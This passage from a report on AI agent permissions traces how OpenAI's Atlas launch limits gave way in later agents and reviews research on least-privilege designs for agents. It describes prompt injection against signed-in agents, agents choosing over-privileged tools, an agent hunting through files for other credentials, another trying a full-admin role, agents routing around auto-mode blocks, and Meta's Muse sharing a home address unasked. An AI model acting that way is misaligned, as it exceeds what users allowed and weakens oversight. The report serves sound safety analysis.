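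If someone signs the agent in to an energy supplier's website, the session lasts 30 days, and the agent checks the account daily, one approval covers 30 visits. Notebookcheck objected that the session now sits somewhere the user cannot see, "while your laptop is shut in a bag".

By late November, the guide also described payments the agent could make after the user confirmed. OpenAI had rewritten the guide under the same title, so new readers would not learn that the product had at first been limited to public pages. OpenAI announced the change to sign-ins in the release notes, but customers who wanted to compare the old and new limits needed an old copy of the guide.

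Users can also loosen the conditions that replaced the limits. By default, the cloud browser asks before opening each new website, as MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* reported in August. Users can instead let ChatGPT check addresses and ask only about those that seem unsafe, or allow every website, which OpenAI advises against. Bookings and payments still require separate confirmation.

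### Dots and saved passwords

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI launched dots, assistants that keep working between conversations. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* gave them a broad scope, describing them as "built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer in the cloud, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* reports that dots can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Users can also give a dot access to their own laptop.

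Dots were first available on the Pro plan, which starts at $100 a month, and on some business plans. On December 2, OpenAI opened them to subscribers on the $20 Plus plan and to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

OpenAI also changed how dots sign in to websites. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) reports that, once the user approves, a dot can use a login saved in ChatGPT's own password manager, in 1Password or on the user's phone. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) also reports the change. With 1Password, the user picks the login and checks the website's address, and OpenAI says it does not show the password to the model.

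An OpenAI agent may have been able to log in to an account with a saved password before December 2, since the August release notes mentioned support for password managers in the cloud browser. The main change in December was that dots could ask to use a saved login. According to Xcelcor, OpenAI has not published a list of the websites where this works.

Dots also share memories with ChatGPT, whereas the Atlas agent could neither read ChatGPT's memories nor add to them. Users can turn sharing off, but this doesn't delete what the dot already has, and they currently cannot view or delete a dot's individual memories. Atlas users could view and archive everything the browser had remembered from the sites they visited.

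OpenAI plans to give dots more access. *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that dots will soon have their own email addresses and that OpenAI is working on live help in meetings.

### The limits in December 2026

The table compares the limits announced for the Atlas agent with what OpenAI's newer agents can do. No single product has all of this access in every version.

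| Limit on the Atlas agent, October 2025 | Position in December 2026 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Could not download files | The desktop app's browser can, and may ask before saving | Lifted |
| Could not read or write ChatGPT's memories | Dots share memories with ChatGPT unless the user turns this off | Lifted, with an off switch |
| Could not reach other apps | ChatGPT Work can use desktop apps on Mac and Windows | Replaced by the user's permission |
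| Could not reach the file system | ChatGPT Work can use local files | Replaced by the user's permission |
| Could not use saved passwords | Dots can sign in with saved logins | Replaced by approval, with the 1Password password hidden from the model |
| Paused on financial sites unless the user was watching | Agents ask before payments, and dots leave money transfers to the user | Replaced by confirmation, or by the user taking over |
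| Did not add pages to the user's browsing history | The cloud browser keeps its data apart from the user's own browser | Kept in the cloud browser |
| Could not use autofill data | The desktop browser supports autofill, but the agent's own use of it is unclear | Unclear, apart from saved logins |
| Could not install extensions | The desktop browser supports extensions, but whether the agent can install them is unclear | Unclear |
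| Could not run code in the browser | Guides to the newer browsers don't mention this limit | Unclear |

OpenAI lifted or replaced six of the ten launch limits and kept one. It turned four of the six into conditions, so users still have some control, though how much depends on whether they read what they approve.

How much the same permission allows also depends on the user's settings. In the desktop app, users choose which apps ChatGPT may use and can put some on an always-allowed list. An agent limited to a spreadsheet program is not much broader than the one in Atlas, while an agent allowed to use every app is far broader.

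### Limits that OpenAI kept or tightened

Limits on handling money have lasted longest. In July 2025, OpenAI's earlier agent refused banking tasks. The Atlas agent could visit a bank's website if the user watched. In December 2026, a dot still cannot transfer money. OpenAI requires the user to take over for that and for changing a password.

Over the same period, however, OpenAI gave ChatGPT more access to financial information. A separate feature lets US customers connect their bank accounts and ask questions about their spending. OpenAI extended it to Plus subscribers in June 2026 and to free users in October. The company seems readier to let ChatGPT view an account than to let an agent move money out of it, perhaps because a customer who loses money will notice and complain.

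Some newer limits are stricter than anything in Atlas. According to TechSpot, a dot has only read-only tools when it does research nobody asked for, so it cannot send a message, change anything in a connected app or control a browser. Any action it takes afterward must go through a separate check. The cloud browser also starts without the user's sign-ins, cookies or open tabs. Atlas users had to choose logged-out mode to get similar protection.

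OpenAI also limited texting when it let Pro subscribers in the United States text their dots in October 2026. It stated that a dot could text only its owner and could not see the owner's other conversations. But the Mac plugin already let ChatGPT Work read a user's conversations and, with approval, write to other people. A limit on one feature is therefore weak evidence of what a vendor's agents can do together.

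Some gaps in access are probably temporary. When OpenAI released its desktop app for Linux in August, the agent could not control other apps there, which OpenAI described in the release notes as "not yet supported". The limit may be due more to unfinished engineering than to caution.

OpenAI has also held back a model because of what it might do with its access. The day before it announced dots, it delayed GPT-6.1 Astra after researchers raised concerns about the model's behavior. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and that the company had to balance this against unauthorized actions. Seven months earlier, OpenAI had presented greater persistence as an improvement to Atlas. The delay didn't change any permissions, but a less persistent agent may be less dangerous with the same access.

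### Whether a successor is a fair comparison

One objection to the table is that it compares different products. Atlas was a browser on the user's Mac, while the cloud browser runs on a remote computer, so a mistake there may not affect the user's own files. People who moved to the desktop app also had to install it and grant it permissions. BirthDayDroid suddenly gained access to the list of accounts on a phone, but no Atlas agent gained access to its user's documents that way.

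But OpenAI itself presented the new products as the continuation of Atlas. In its guide to the closure, titled *Evolving Atlas into ChatGPT for browser-based agentic work*, it recommended the desktop app and listed downloads and support for account logins among the improvements. According to the release notes, users could export their cookies and passwords to the app. Anyone who followed this advice moved from an agent that could not access local files to one that could, although both came from OpenAI and did much the same job.

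The comparison is therefore a fair account of how access changed across one vendor's agents, but it doesn't show permission creep in Atlas. Tracking Atlas the way Wei and colleagues tracked Android apps would have shown an agent that gained no access in its first 17 updates and then disappeared. Similarly, in Zoom's app store, most existing apps kept the same permissions while newer ones requested more.

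The cloud browser avoids this problem because OpenAI changed the limits on signing in and on payments in the same product, within months, and described both versions in the same guide. This is the clearest case of a launch limit that did not last. But it is one case from one company, and OpenAI had signaled that the limits applied "at launch", so it doesn't show what would happen to a limit that a vendor had promised to keep.

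### Competition with Muse and the cost of running agents

OpenAI's dots compete with Meta's personal agent, Muse. TechSpot reported that Muse was getting a lot of attention when dots launched, and *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) names the startup Instinct as another rival. An assistant that can't sign in to a customer's accounts will seem less useful than one that can, so each vendor has a reason to match the others' access.

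OpenAI also needs income. Forlini cites reports that the company was struggling to raise $20 billion from investors and expected to spend $45 billion more than it earned in 2026. None of this proves that competition caused OpenAI to lift a particular limit. It had already given ChatGPT Work access to local files in July and to signed-in websites in August, before it had dots to compete with Muse.

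A simpler explanation is that the features are useful. An agent with access to signed-in websites can book an appointment at a motor vehicle office or look up the cost of an X-ray on an insurer's website. It can do neither with public pages alone. Customers who pay for an agent presumably want it to do such things. In the terms used for app developers, the gain from the feature is large and easy to see.

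OpenAI may also gain data. On personal plans, one setting controls whether it may use conversations to train its models, and Xcelcor reports that this setting also covers a dot's actions and data from connected apps. In Atlas, OpenAI didn't train on the content of pages people browsed unless they opted in, but their chat setting applied to content they attached to a chat. OpenAI states that it doesn't use connected medical records for training or for targeting ads.

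Computing costs have held back agents much more than apps. An app can read a contact list for almost nothing, while every task an agent performs costs its vendor money. When Ortiz asked why dots were at first limited to Pro subscribers, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that they needed a lot of computing power and that a limited release would help the company and its users learn how people use them. OpenAI credited the December expansion to greater efficiency. By its own measure, the new GPT-6.2 Sol model costs about a seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on harder everyday tasks.

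Efficiency explains why more people can have a dot, but not why a dot can reach more of their accounts. When a vendor's costs fall, it can also afford to let its agents do more for each customer, so limits set by cost are likely to weaken as models get cheaper.

According to TechSpot, Meta's agent Muse gave a user's home address to someone on Facebook Marketplace without permission and invited that person there. Meta also tried having human contractors handle calls for Muse in an internal experiment, but rolled back this expansion after employees raised privacy concerns, before it became a standard part of the product. The address incident is a different kind of problem, because an agent that arranges sales may need the address, and the harm came from how Muse used it.

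### Whether better safeguards justify wider access

OpenAI argues that it can give agents more access because its protections have grown too. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes rules that users can set for themselves, a protected workspace for each dot, secure sign-ins and a separate check before a dot acts. On this view, the Atlas limits were crude substitutes for protections that OpenAI had not yet built, and once the model could no longer see a password, there was less reason to forbid the agent from using one.

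People who want an agent to work in an account it can't open may paste the password into the chat, where OpenAI's protections don't apply. A secure form is safer. The rule against saved passwords protected users only if they didn't try to work around it.

Hiding the password stops an attacker from learning it and trying it on other sites, but not from misusing an account the agent has already signed in to. The main danger is prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page, email or document to make the agent do something its user did not ask for. If this happens after the agent has signed in, the attacker does not need the password, just as the thieves who stole Drift's tokens did not need passwords.

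OpenAI acknowledges that some of this risk remains. In October 2025, it warned that its safeguards would not stop every attack on the Atlas agent. In December 2026, it still said in its guidance on dots that its defenses reduce the risk of unwanted actions but "do not eliminate it", as Xcelcor reports. OpenAI thus widened access after reducing the risk by an unknown amount.

Total harm can rise even as the risk per task falls. Suppose new protections stop 80% of the attacks that used to succeed, but people give their agents ten times as many tasks in signed-in accounts. Successful attacks would then double. To judge whether safeguards have kept pace, outsiders would need to know how often attacks succeed, how many tasks agents perform and how much an attacker can do in the accounts involved.

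### Websites that refuse agents

Vendors cannot lift some of the limits on their agents. Amazon has blocked Muse's attempts to shop in its store, arguing that the agent did not identify itself properly, and TechSpot reports that Amazon is working to block agents from Google and OpenAI too. According to OpenAI's guide to the cloud browser, each website decides whether to let the agent in. A website's block meets the test for a binding limit better than anything OpenAI announced for Atlas, because OpenAI cannot remove it without the website's agreement.

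Such refusals protect users only by accident. A store may turn agents away for commercial reasons, and a website that admits them has no particular reason to check whether an agent is doing what its user wanted. Vendors are also trying to reduce refusals. OpenAI says it works with website operators to expand access, and it publishes instructions for those who want to let its agents in.

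## AI agents that choose their own tools, and limits set for each task

The developer of a flashlight app decides before release when the app will read the phone's location. In an AI agent, a model chooses which tools to use during each task. A tool is a function such as searching a mailbox or paying an invoice. How an agent uses its access therefore depends on the model as well as the developer's code. If the vendor replaces the model, the agent may start using permissions it already had but had not used, and its list of permissions will not change.

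### Why agents start with broad access

The developer of a receipt scanner knows that it will need the camera, but the developer of a general assistant doesn't know whether the next request will be to book a flight or correct a spreadsheet, and the assistant can do neither without the right tool. One way to prepare is to provide many tools and broad credentials from the start. An agent developer who does this may be preparing for tasks that nobody has thought of yet, whereas a browser extension developer who requests a permission early usually has a particular feature in mind. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue against relying on a broad credential in this way and want the system to decide whether to allow each action when the agent attempts it.

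Parkinson and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that connects to GitHub with a broad access token. It can use about 40 tools in every project its user can reach, and 16 of those tools can make changes. To summarize the open issues in one project, it needs two read-only tools. A narrower token would be enough for that request, but the next request may be to repair code, and the one after that may concern a different project.

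The usual tests for overprivilege compare the permissions a program holds with those it has used, so they would miss access that an agent needs at some point but not for its current task. If the assistant used all 40 tools over a year, such a test would find no surplus, even though the assistant needed only two of the tools to summarize the issues.

Some developers do limit their agents. In interviews with 35 developers for *The Perils of Agency* (2026), 8 described restricting which tools their agents could reach or how the agents could use them, and 9 described controls on access to data and tools. One developer had turned an agent into a predefined workflow, which makes it more predictable but more like ordinary software.

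*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) argues that reviewing an agent's permissions one at a time can also miss what it can do by combining them. For example, an agent that can't open the payroll records may be allowed to approve another agent's request to open them.

### Choosing a stronger tool than the task needs

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents choose the least powerful tool that will do the job. It used 544 simulated scenarios, each with a request and six tools. Three tools had low privileges and three had higher ones, such as administrator rights or access to more data. To answer a question about the user's calendar, for instance, an agent might use a tool that reads only the calendar or one that can also open email and files.

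Any of the six tools could complete the task alone, so an agent never needed a stronger one. Two language models checked this for every scenario, and human reviewers then discarded doubtful cases. The researchers also made the weaker tools fail temporarily, for example with a connection error, and gave the agent up to five turns. They counted a case as over-privileged if the agent used a stronger tool before trying all the weaker ones.

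Six of the 11 models did this in more than 30% of cases. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, but below 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5. A vendor could therefore greatly change how often an agent used its broadest access just by switching models.

Agents made many of these choices because weaker tools had failed. GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in 5 scenarios, after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. In most models, the most common errors were using administrator rights and skipping a safety check. Qwen3.5-397B made each of these errors in over 40% of the relevant scenarios, but affected more people or systems than necessary in only 13%.

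Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It reduced one small model's rate of over-privileged choices from 68.8% to 62.5% but raised another's from 50.4% to 60.7%. This makes sense, because the requests were not harmful. Training models to choose weaker tools worked better and brought Qwen3-8B's rate down to 27%.

The tools and failures in this study were artificial. In real work, a weaker tool that keeps failing may be broken, and switching to a stronger one may be sensible. But Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, has seen similar behavior in its own work. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that failed to sign in to a service and began searching through files for other credentials instead of asking for permission. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), an agent asked to set up read-only access to billing tried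 to use a role with full administrative control.

### Showing the model how powerful each tool is

A model may choose a powerful tool because nothing tells it how powerful the tool is. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models in October 2026. They added a label to each tool's description with its class of access (read, write or administer) and a privilege rating from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the user wants to change an employee's manager. The three tools that go through the normal personnel process were rated 3 or 4, while those that bypass it or use master credentials were rated 8 or 9.

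On four of the five larger models, the labels cut the rate of premature over-privileged choices by half to two-thirds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 started at 1.5% and had little room to improve. But the models often tried the weaker tools first and then used a stronger one anyway:

| Model | Premature use of a stronger tool, without and with labels | Finished without a stronger tool, without and with labels | Finished without a stronger tool, with labels and an instruction |
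|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6%, 5.7% | 3.9%, 5.7% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0%, 5.5% | 5.5%, 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4%, 19.1% | 18.8%, 21.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7%, 2.4% | 50.9%, 52.4% | 65.8% |

The instruction told the model to use the minimum permissions necessary and to retry at the same level after a failure. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, the model tried one ordinary tool, got an error and switched to a stronger tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools before using the same stronger one. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, and the retry succeeded.

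The models were responding to the content of the labels, since labels of the same form that gave each tool's response time did not reduce over-privileged choices on any model. The main test was a best case because the costs perfectly separated the weaker tools from the stronger ones. When the researchers replaced 30% of the costs with random numbers in a smaller test, most of the effect remained. This is encouraging for developers who can't label every tool correctly, but it also means a model may follow a wrong label.

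An agent can also avoid stronger tools by giving up. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually tried each ordinary tool once and then reported that all had failed, so without labels it completed only 19.9% of the scenarios. The rates for individual models are also uncertain, since Llama-3.1-8B made premature choices in 55.9% of scenarios in the first study but 12.9% in the second. The second study also left out some newer models that were already available, such as Claude Sonnet 5.

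Parkinson and colleagues conclude that labels take little effort to add to enforcement but cannot replace it. Even under the best conditions they tried, five of the eight models finished fewer than a third of the scenarios without using a stronger tool.

### What a high approval rate proves

One way to enforce limits is to ask the user before each sensitive action. Anthropic's 93% approval rate, mentioned earlier, is for such prompts in Claude Code. The rate alone can't show that users don't read the prompts, though people often cite it as evidence of this, because it doesn't measure how many of the actions were unwanted. Suppose users refuse 70 of 1,000 prompts. They may have judged every prompt correctly if 70 of the actions were unwanted, but if 140 were, they approved at least half of the unwanted ones.

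By August 2026 the approval rate was 97%, according to Anthropic. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented, so they do sometimes examine what the agent proposes. But they may reject a plan for reasons unrelated to access, such as wanting the work done differently.

An experiment provides stronger evidence that users approve prompts out of habit. Anthropic had a research company hire 1,053 testers for a coding study and replace one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts. The testers may have been less careful than ordinary users because they were not working on their own projects and had less to lose. Anthropic also published the result to support its decision to replace most prompts with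 automated review.

Users had already been removing approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run without asking, and most of these users had rules broad enough to permit almost anything. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. The agent's access in practice was growing without a new release, so a researcher comparing versions would not have noticed.

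In the automated review, called auto mode, a second model decides whether an action may go ahead. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the experiment. In earlier tests, it blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. When auto mode blocks something, the agent usually looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August. It examines how the agent uses its access, but the agent keeps that access between tasks.

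### Access for one trip

Task-scoped access ends when the task does. Suppose someone tells an agent, "Book me the cheapest return flight from Madrid to Berlin, leaving on March 3 and coming back on March 5, for no more than €300, and put it in my calendar." A system could handle the request in four steps:

1. It derives the access the request requires, which is to search for flights on those dates, buy one ticket for at most €300 and add the flights to the calendar. The agent has no need to read email or change existing appointments.
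2. It grants that access to the agent for this task only.
3. It checks each action against the request before the action takes effect.
4. It withdraws the access once the agent has bought the ticket and updated the calendar.

The table compares this with an agent that has permanent permission to buy tickets and edit the calendar.

| What the agent tries to do | With permanent access | With access for this trip |
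|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheapest ticket, at €270 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Buy a more convenient ticket, at €340 | Allowed | The user has to approve it |
| Add the flights to the calendar | Allowed | Allowed |
| Move a meeting that clashes with the flight | Allowed | The user has to approve it |
| Buy another ticket a week later | Allowed | Refused, because the access has ended |

Ordinary OAuth scopes can't express most of these differences. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a scope can let an agent make payments but doesn't specify the amount or the recipient. Narrower scopes would help only a little. A limit of €500 per payment would still let an agent spend €499 when its user had asked it to spend €100.

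The hardest step is working out what access the task requires. The airline may ask for a passport number that wasn't in the request, and the user may expect the agent to find it in a stored document. If the system interprets the request too narrowly, it will interrupt the user with questions, but if it allows for everything a traveler might want, the agent will again have more access than it needs. Withdrawing access also has a drawback, because the agent then can't rebook a canceled flight overnight without a new request.

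### Three designs and what they ask of users

AgenTRIM, a system from Fujitsu, limits which tools an agent can choose at each step (Betser, Bose and colleagues, *AgenTRIM*, 2026). Before anyone uses the agent, the system examines its code and runs it to find out which tools it has. In tests on 500 agents, this found 99.7% of the tools. This inventory is useful because developers don't always know what their software can access, like the app developer who learned about a library's permissions from a store warning.

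By default, AgenTRIM classifies tools that only read data as low-risk and tools that make lasting changes as high-risk. An agent searching for flights has all the low-risk tools and no others. When it proposes to buy a ticket, only the purchasing tool is available, and a second model checks the purchase against a summary of the task so far. If the agent proposes a search and a purchase together, the purchase waits.

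Betser and colleagues tested AgenTRIM on 97 tasks involving office work, messaging, banking and travel. Agents completed more tasks with it than without it, so wrong refusals can't have done much damage overall. Refusals go back to the agent, so the user isn't prompted but may not find out about a mistaken one. The main weakness is that every read-only tool is available while the agent is gathering information. An agent searching for flights could still read the user's medical letters unless someone had classed the tool for reading them as high-risk.

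PAuth, designed by Sharma and colleagues, is stricter. The airline and the calendar service each receive the text of the request, signed by the user, and use a language model to work out which actions to expect. If the request is to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, the bank expects one payment of exactly that amount. The card company signs the balance it reports, so the bank can verify the calculation without trusting the agent. PAuth prompts the user about any action that doesn't match.

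When requests were fully specified, PAuth let agents complete all 100 test tasks without a question to the user, and it flagged all 634 actions that departed from the tasks, such as payments of the wrong amount. When Sharma and colleagues used the original wording of the tasks, 71 went through and 29 led to a question for the user, because a detail was missing or the agent would have had to look it up. For example, the original request for a calendar reminder in one travel task gave no time, so the researchers added 18:00 to 19:00 in the fully specified version.

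PAuth's result for fully specified requests is impressive, but few people write requests so precisely. PAuth can check a request for the cheapest hotel because a service can calculate the answer from a list. If the user wants the most pleasant-looking hotel, the choice depends on the agent's judgment. The hotel's server can't work out in advance which booking to expect, so the user would have to confirm it.

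Still, PAuth requires much less work from users than approving each action would. Of the 100 tasks, 44 involved at least three actions and 26 at least five. PAuth relies on people carefully reviewing each request before they submit it, and they may be more willing to do this for one request than for a series of commands. The services pay between 0.2 and 3.8 cents per task for the language model. Each service can read the whole request, so an airline might learn the purpose of a trip if the user mentioned it.

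Parkinson and colleagues proposed elastic least privilege, in which an agent starts with a small amount of access and can request more, up to a maximum set by its owner. Each grant has a time limit and uses part of a budget that refills gradually. In their example, the longest grant is 60 minutes divided by the permission's weight, which is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administering. An agent could therefore get permission to read for an hour, but to write for only 20 minutes. Grants use more of the budget if the agent keeps asking, or if it comes close to holding a combination of permissions that the rules forbid.

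In a simulation of an agent repairing software, the agent first borrows read access for six minutes at 1.5 units a minute. It then borrows write access too, which raises the rate to 14 units a minute, and returns both six minutes later. The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. Borrowing both for 20 minutes at the start would have come to 240 units. The agent saves units by returning access early, whereas an app developer gains almost nothing by removing an old permission.

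Parkinson and colleagues chose these numbers to illustrate the idea, and nobody has yet tested the whole system. The experiment with privilege labels tested one part of it, by showing models each tool's privilege level without enforcing a budget. Labels alone mostly delayed the use of stronger tools, so an agent would probably need an enforced budget as well.

Elastic least privilege could also block legitimate work. The rules forbid a session that has handled both private data and untrusted public content from publishing anything, even after the agent has returned its access. A developer who wants to move private code into a public project would need the owner's approval. If the agent exceeds its budget, the system combines the agent's outstanding requests into one question for the owner.

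Permission creep could return, giving the agent broad access again, if the owner approves additions to its permanent access without much thought. When an agent repeatedly borrows the same access, the system suggests making it permanent. It also suggests removing permanent access that the agent doesn't use, but Parkinson and colleagues warn that additions that seem reasonable one by one can accumulate.

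### Who could require these limits

A vendor that runs both the agent and its platform has to impose limits on itself. Anthropic provides Claude Code, its permission prompts and the model that now replaces most of those prompts. OpenAI decided when its dots could sign in with saved passwords. Vendors have a reason to prevent mistakes, which hurt their own staff and customers, but they also want agents to work without interruption. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Automatic checks on an agent that keeps its broad access serve both aims better than limits that make users ask for access again.

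The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a statement of AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a companion report on managing agents. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. It recommends that agents have only the access their current task requires, and divides the work as follows:

- Agent developers should tie permissions to the task instead of to the agent's lasting identity. They should also check access before an agent uses a tool, and limit how often it can call tools so that attempts to gain more access become visible.
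- Deployers, such as a company that uses an agent in its business, should adapt the limits to their own circumstances. They should require new approval for anything outside those limits and avoid giving agents excessive control over the computers they run on.
- Cloud platforms should provide isolated environments with restricted access to files and networks.

These are recommendations, and the companion report acknowledges that no enforceable regulation yet requires least privilege for agents. It also assigns responsibility for isolating an agent to whoever controls the product, which may be a business customer and its cloud provider, but is the vendor when someone subscribes to the vendor's own agent.

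Companies can impose some limits on the agents their employees use. In Claude Code, administrators can turn off auto mode or set another mode for the whole organization. An individual subscriber has no administrator, so outside limits are most likely to come from the services the agent uses. PAuth gives those services a way to impose them, because a bank can question a payment regardless of what the agent's vendor prefers. A bank that has to refund mistaken payments may find this worth a few cents per task. An online store has less reason to ask whether a customer's agent has bought too much, because it wants to make the sale.
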